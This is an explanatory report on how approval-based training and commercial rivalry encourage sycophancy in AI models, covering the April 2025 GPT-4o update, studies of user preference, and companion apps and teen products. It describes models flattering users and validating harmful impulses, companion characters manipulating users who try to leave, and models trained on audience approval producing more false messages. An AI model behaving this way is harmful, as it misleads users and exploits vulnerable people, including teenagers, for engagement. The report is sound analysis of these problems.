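A lab can use more than people's ratings to reward answers in training. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it scores answers by combining several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

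Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and another explains the flaw. If users give the praise more thumbs-ups, training on those ratings makes the assistant more likely to praise the next bad plan. This can happen without anyone at the lab intending it, because engineers may treat a thumbs-up as a sign that the answer helped, which it often is.

Approval can matter again when the lab chooses which version to release. In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the lab compares the two groups' ratings and habits. A version that happens to flatter more can win the test. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people can prefer answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

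An invented example shows how competition adds to the problem. Users choose between a careful assistant and a flattering one, and the flattering one has an advantage of 0.5 in how much people like its answers. A logit model, a standard way to turn such advantages into market shares, gives its share as:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

The flattering assistant takes about 62% of users, even if its advice serves them worse. If people could judge the advice itself, and the careful assistant were better by the same 0.5, the flattering one would get only 38%. But they often can't, so the careful lab has a reason to copy its rival. If it does, each lab gets half the users, the same share as if neither flattered, but all users get worse advice.

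The advantage can also build up slowly. Ten updates that each add 0.05 produce the same 0.5. Each new version would win only about 51% of comparisons with the one before, so an engineer looking at any single update would see a slightly more popular model.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and users quickly complained about the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious problems: the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

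The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, their stored memories and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't publish the weights it gave the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

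| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good results |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

OpenAI considered holding back a popular update because of a few testers' impressions, but released it and later called this "the wrong call." Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version every day. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but did not report that result.

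The two accounts also differ on what testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, OpenAI had been specifically warned about sycophancy, which makes the decision harder to excuse as an oversight.

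On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring a version from late March, which took about a day. That version was probably too flattering as well, because Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at math, science and coding.

OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, but someone can be satisfied for months with an assistant that never corrects them. In a fuller account on May 2, OpenAI made a stronger promise to add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over bad behavior even when the A/B results looked good. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether it kept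 this promise, since a lab rarely announces the updates it decided not to release.

OpenAI had relied on user preferences well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that a shift toward one-click feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI collected this feedback by showing ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and trained the model on the answers they preferred, according to a longer version of the Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

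Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump." Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. This is the most direct evidence that a real product can win more approval from users without becoming much more capable. However, OpenAI has not published the underlying data, and people may also have liked GPT-4o for harmless reasons such as clearer writing.

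The possible harms of flattery include mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having such crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. It is impossible to tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how large a causal role AI plays.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

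In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable." Many users were angry. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human."

On August 8, Altman announced that subscribers to the $20 plan could keep using GPT-4o (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes the model's return as a swift reversal. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, OpenAI made the model available by default to all paying users within days, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

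The protest had other causes besides the loss of a flattering companion. Altman admitted that a fault in the system that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day, and some subscribers told OpenAI that they needed time to move their creative work to another model. Still, OpenAI learned from the episode that making an assistant less agreeable could drive away paying customers.

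According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a "code red" memo, referring to the kind of training data that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

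These memos show that rivalry affected what OpenAI asked its staff to work on, but not that it made ChatGPT more flattering. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable." In October, OpenAI had reported a 65% reduction in responses that broke its guidelines on mental health.

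On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got 15 days. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who were about one in fifteen, so if the 0.1% covers everyone, roughly 1.5% of paying users still picked GPT-4o. Developers could continue to use the model in their own products (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

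### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the most prominent experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged the person in their position to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

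| Effect of the supportive replies, compared with critical ones | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. In the live chat, some participants may have been in the right, so a stronger belief in their own position isn't always an error. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad judgment, because outside readers had already agreed on who was wrong.

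Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. In the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again. A lab that relied on these ratings would choose the supportive model, even though it left people less willing to apologize.

However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so their results could reflect a dislike of being criticized more than enjoyment of being supported. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. After 500 people tried all three, unlabelled and in random order, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they would most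 like to keep talking to.

If the other two chatbots split the remaining choices evenly, the sycophantic one had an advantage of about 0.88 over each, compared with 0.5 in the invented example. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value its objective advice. But more than 45% chose one of the less flattering styles even when discussing personal problems, so a lab could attract many users without flattery.

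Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a sycophantic chatbot talked to it every other day and became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral chatbot. The difference is small, but it would be worrying if it grew over months of use. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

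Neither team measured whether flattery makes people return of their own accord. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled the conversations themselves. The best evidence on actual return visits is still what OpenAI's employees told reporters about GPT-4o.

### Is there a limit to how much flattery people like?

A lab may gain little from making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain compared a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three versions of it that had been given different instructions. One version put accuracy above agreement, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. The researchers first tested each version's accuracy while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The accuracy-focused version scored 81.9%, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version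 8.7%.

Then 200 people discussed political topics with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

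The result suggests that an ordinary assistant may already be agreeable enough to satisfy most people. If so, a lab has little reason to add flattery but risks lower ratings if it removes what is there. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, so sycophancy may do less harm in some everyday tasks than in personal conflicts.

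People also seem able to recognize strong flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found in an experiment that participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots designed to avoid it. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the first kind of chatbot would be higher than one of the second about 95% of the time. The gradual changes a lab might make in ordinary updates would be much harder to spot.

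### Why do users think it happens?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users thought ChatGPT flattered them to keep them engaged, and that it ended replies with offers such as "Would you like me to..." for the same reason. Others attributed the flattery to how the models are trained.

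Users found sensible ways to test for flattery. Some submitted deliberately bad ideas, pretended that their own work was someone else's, or gave the same request to several assistants. A few reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. Users' memories of past versions are less reliable than these tests. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

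The suspicion about engagement is partly right in GPT-4o's case, since people's approval affected both its training and its release. But a follow-up offer can also be useful, and readers can't tell from an answer's wording why a lab trained the model to write it. Some Reddit users objected to sycophancy, but others who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought out affirming answers and found them comforting. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing sycophancy entirely. Their evidence supports keeping warmth and encouragement, but a model can offer both without agreeing with something false.

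The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to flattery and agreement, so they can't tell how common these views are among ordinary users.

### What happens when models train to win an audience?

*Moloch's Bargain* tests the effect of competition more directly than the studies of flattery do. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different personalities, who chose between the messages. El and Zou then used the majority's favorite to train the model.

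The researchers tried two training methods. The table gives results for the one in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A score above 50% means the trained model beat its original version.

| Task | Model | Success against its original version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
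| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Election messages | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False or misleading messages increased in five of the six cases. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where they almost tripled. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood.

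The sales results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%. Misleading pitches were also rare. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about nine to thirteen. El and Zou ran their grading software three times and got consistent results, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few cases.

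A simulated audience is also a poor substitute for real customers because it can't buy a product, discover that the pitch was false and avoid the seller next time. It may also favor the writing habits of the model that simulates it. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result of 55.9%. They did not do the same check for the election messages or social media posts, where false statements increased more.

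The experiment measured deception rather than flattery, but its training resembles how a lab rewards an assistant for answers that users prefer. False statements became more common because some of the winning messages contained them.

### Does usefulness matter more?

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is often true. Someone who uses an assistant to write software will soon leave if the code doesn't run, no matter how much the assistant praises their ideas.

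The argument is weaker for personal advice, where people may never learn whether the assistant was right. A lab can't tell from return visits whether a user got good advice or enjoyed being told that an argument was entirely their partner's fault. It could separate the two by checking whether its most popular updates also improve accuracy on tasks with known answers. GPT-4o's early versions did poorly on that check because their popularity rose much more than their science and reasoning scores.

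The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes a different case against blaming competition, arguing that A/B tests have probably had little influence on models so far because each test gives the lab only one piece of information, whether to accept an update. This is a good reason to doubt that such tests alone could teach a model elaborate ways to keep people engaged. But training on millions of user preferences gives a model far more to learn from, and OpenAI used both methods. The post also warns that A/B testing could become more influential as companies compete to personalize their assistants.

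Labs have reasons to limit flattery too. The April update embarrassed OpenAI within two days, and families later sued the company over suicides and delusions. OpenAI cited GPT-5's more restrained style when presenting the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. A lab that advertises low sycophancy may appeal especially to businesses, since a company gains nothing from an assistant that approves its employees' mistakes.

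Other developers' models had the same problem as OpenAI's. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more on average, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or 87% of the time. In 2,000 conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

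The companies behind these models earn money in very different ways, so a shared cause such as training on human ratings probably explains much of the result. Competition for consumers could still make sycophancy worse, and an average can hide large differences between companies. The tests covered models from GPT-4o's generation, which the labs have since replaced. In Naveed and Fain's more recent study, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language research. But they tested only one small model, so their study can't show which lab now has the least sycophantic assistant. Researchers could find out by running the same test on each lab's current consumer product, including the hidden instructions that ordinary users get.

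### Should labs owe their users loyalty?

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange proposes treating a developer somewhat like a trustee or a financial adviser. Lange argues that people who use an assistant for months come to rely on a company whose decisions they can't check, so the company should owe them a duty of loyalty. That duty would forbid it from putting engagement ahead of their welfare.

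Under this duty, a conflict of interest is wrong even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business that the trustee profits from has broken the duty even if the investment does well. Similarly, a lab that shaped its assistant's answers to increase return visits would break the duty, even without proof that the answers hurt someone. This would avoid the difficulty of proving that flattery caused a particular person's crisis.

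Lange sees no conflict in using popularity measures that track whether users benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, and they become a problem of loyalty when a lab knows they are misleading but keeps relying on them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create the clearest conflict. Lange wants labs to separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behavior, allow independent reviews of training, record the reasons for each decision, and name the people accountable.

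The most demanding part of the proposal is that a lab must stop an activity if it can't remove the conflict or keep it from affecting its judgment. Almost every commercial assistant depends on people coming back, so a strict reading could rule out much ordinary product testing. Lange cites critics of similar proposals for social media, who doubt that anyone could enforce such duties across a huge number of users and worry that calling them duties of loyalty could discourage stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over long periods and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

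GPT-4o's retirement shows how a lab's duties could conflict. Lange also thinks developers should warn users about major changes and give them time to adjust, which OpenAI failed to do in August 2025. But loyalty might require a lab to quickly make a sycophantic model less agreeable, even if its users object. A short transition with clear reasons would satisfy both duties better than removing the old model abruptly or keeping it indefinitely.

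Separating teams wouldn't be enough to prevent another release like the one in April 2025. OpenAI already had a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and its members had noticed the problem but lacked the power to stop the update.

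## How has rivalry shaped companion chatbots and products for teenagers?

Companion chatbots are designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, and people use them mainly for their warmth. In general assistants, by contrast, flattery is mostly a side effect of how labs train and test them. Companions also appeal to teenagers, so developers have had to decide how attached they want young users to become. Reporters have traced some of these decisions to rivalry, but for others the link is only a reasonable guess.

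### Why companions attract developers

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and all three bring in more when people stay longer. Many apps have sessions as long as those of video games, though they also lose many users over time, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). About half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions on the app, which is one of the best known, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

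Someone in a relationship with a companion chatbot can't easily switch to a competitor, because the competitor's chatbot would be a different character with no shared history. Users of ordinary assistants mostly don't face this obstacle. Teenagers are attractive customers because they have free time and may keep their habits for years.

Attachment also makes bad advice riskier. A person who would ignore bad advice from a search engine may follow it when it seems to come from a friend, and a teenager has less experience to judge it by. Companions can also relieve loneliness, as De Freitas's earlier research found. But the company's interests conflict with the user's when the user wants to stop talking.

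### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
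|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Some press reports, such as Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, give an earlier figure of 43%. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app that sold no premium extras. The researchers had predicted that it would behave differently, but one app is too few to show that the business model was the reason.

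"Manipulation" covers a wide range of replies here. The most common kind made users feel they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without bad intent. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of the goodbyes still drew a manipulative response. In about one in twenty, the character used the language of physical restraint or told the user they couldn't go.

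The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They paid 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, which answered each person's goodbye with one of six replies chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (the neutral reply was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
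|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The paper's headline result, that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, but they weren't staying for enjoyment. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

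Hinting at a secret is the most worrying tactic because it kept people in the conversation longest without making them more inclined to quit. A company that judged replies by time spent and cancellations would probably keep it and drop the clingier ones. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a deep relationship.

The experiments covered a single conversation with paid participants, so they can't show whether these replies bring people back the next day. The test of the apps also doesn't show that the companies wanted this behavior, because users create many of Character.AI's characters and a model can learn clingy dialogue from romantic fiction. Establishing what the companies intended would require their training instructions and the results of their product tests.

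### xAI's characters and OpenAI's adult mode

xAI added animated companions to Grok in July 2025. The best known, a flirtatious anime character called Ani, had an affection score that rose as the user talked to her and unlocked more intimate behavior. Users needed a paid subscription for full access. The scoring system gave people a reason to return, and looser limits on sexual content set Grok apart from ChatGPT, as TechSpot noted. This suggests that xAI hoped to attract customers its rivals turned away, but the design of a product is only indirect evidence of why a company built it.

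In August 2025, Sam Altman told the interviewer Cleo Abram that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, giving this as an example of choosing what was good for the world over what would help the company win. Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing the principle of treating "adult users like adults."

Altman announced the plan in the same month that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT told staff about the greatest competitive pressure the company had faced. The timing makes rivalry a plausible motive, and Altman's August remark shows he saw a commercial advantage in sexual content. But neither shows that he approved the plan because of a competitor.

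Advisers warned that ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" could lead to unhealthy attachment, and failures in age checks could have exposed millions of minors to explicit material, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI delayed the feature twice. A spokesperson said the company was focusing on work that mattered to more users, including "gains in intelligence" and personality improvements (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*).

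In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Competition may also have contributed, because a controversial feature for a minority of users would have been easy to postpone if OpenAI needed its engineers to catch up with Gemini.

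### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It also allowed them to produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

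Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them (brainai-pro.pages.dev, *Meta's internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors*, 2025, a summary of The Verge's coverage). Reuters reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which makes Meta's explanation hard to accept in full. Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and complained that it had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). The document shows what Meta's rules allowed, but not how often its chatbots had romantic conversations with children.

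The evidence of rivalry is more direct here than in the other cases. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed employees, that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen limits on Meta's chatbots, complaining that the company had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and must not miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards, and the report doesn't show that he knew about the passages on children. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

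### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI let users talk to millions of characters, including versions of celebrities and cartoon figures, and marketed itself as "AI that feels alive," according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families sued the following year.

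On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). This went further than the other companies' measures because it took the main product away from a group of enthusiastic users. Lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers came before the decision, so they explain it better than competition does. Competition would normally discourage such a ban, because a teenager who loses one companion app can download another.

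Child safety advocates praised the ban but doubted that the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that teenagers attached to a companion might harm themselves if they lost it too suddenly (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

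Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. The bankruptcy can't be attributed to the ban alone, since the company also faced lawsuits and investigations by several states. Attorneys general pointed out that its limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

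The company planned to auction its Character AI platform on December 1, along with the private chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors (Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The number of minors could be higher, because some may have lied about their age. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy court had appointed a monitor to review the sale.

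The only disclosed bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy auction had existed for only a day when it bid $10 million, less than 50 cents per American account. The deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, and 42 attorneys general tried to stop it, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. They argued that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

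### The safeguards that labs promote to parents

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the controls "just one piece of the puzzle" (Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*). In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction software worldwide, which turns on extra protections for users who appear to be minors.

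OpenAI combined these features in a separate version in August, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, writes in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026) that the company's rules for how its models should treat minors prohibit romance, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims that ChatGPT is human or sentient. OpenAI promotes the product to parents as a study aid, with quizzes and step-by-step help. O'Leary writes that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't show how many also use it for companionship.

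Age prediction involves a trade-off that O'Leary's post doesn't quantify. Suppose an assistant has 10 million teenage users and 90 million adult ones, and its software recognizes 90% of the teenagers while mistaking 5% of the adults for teenagers:

teenagers missed = 10% × 10 million = 1 million

adults restricted by mistake = 5% × 90 million = 4.5 million

A stricter age-detection setting would catch more teenagers but annoy more adults, some of whom would try a competitor. A lab under pressure to grow therefore has a reason to choose a looser setting. Parents can't tell which setting it chose unless it publishes how often it mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers.

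ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have had little independent testing. In October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the first parental controls within minutes by logging out and making a new account. Age prediction might now catch a teenager who did that, but we can't tell how often from one journalist's attempt. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warned that the new version still had limits in age prediction and parental monitoring. A better test would have teenagers, with their parents' consent, use new accounts for several weeks while researchers recorded how many the software recognized as teenagers and whether it responded properly to warning signs.

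### What investigators and courts have established

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC asked the companies, among other things, how they make money from engagement, so their answers could show whether growth targets influenced decisions about young users. But the agency was using its power to conduct general studies, which does not involve accusing anyone of breaking the law, and such studies often take years to produce a public report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers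 to consumers (Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*).

Most of the claims about deaths remain allegations. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their 16-year-old son, Adam, plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done both, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers later in the same conversation.

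| Case | Claim or finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The chatbots contributed to a boy's suicide | Allegation, settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT helped a boy plan his suicide | Allegation, which OpenAI denies |
| States' investigation of Character.AI | Potential privacy and consumer protection violations | Investigators' view, not a court ruling |
| Italian regulator and Replika | Breaches of data protection law, including inadequate age checks | Finding, with a €5 million fine |

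In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five wrongful-death cases that companion companies have settled. A settlement doesn't establish that a product caused a death, and it means the public may never see the internal documents that a trial would have revealed.

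### California's new rules

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It required companies to have a plan for conversations about suicide and to tell users they were talking to a machine when they might think otherwise. If the company knew a user was a minor, it also had to remind them every three hours to take a break.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), it covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably also applies to some general assistants. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They can't rely on users to state their age honestly.

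*SB 1119*, reproduced in full by GovBuddy (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. It also turns off notifications and most memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romance with children, flattering them excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a company must alert parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law is weaker, because it lets the company connect the child to a crisis line instead when the threat is imminent.

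Most of these rules begin on July 1, 2027. Prosecutors can then seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company $500 million. The rules will also forbid companies to sell children's personal information from chats, but this ban will start too late to cover the Character.AI auction.

OpenAI supported the law after opposing a similar California bill the year before (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). In January 2026 it had also joined Common Sense Media (2026) in backing a single ballot measure to replace their two competing ones. A law that binds every company is attractive to one worried about rivals because it removes much of the risk of acting alone. If OpenAI alone limited teenagers to two hours a day, some would move to another assistant. OpenAI announced its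 support 13 days after launching ChatGPT for Teens, and its statement presented the product as an example of what the law would require.

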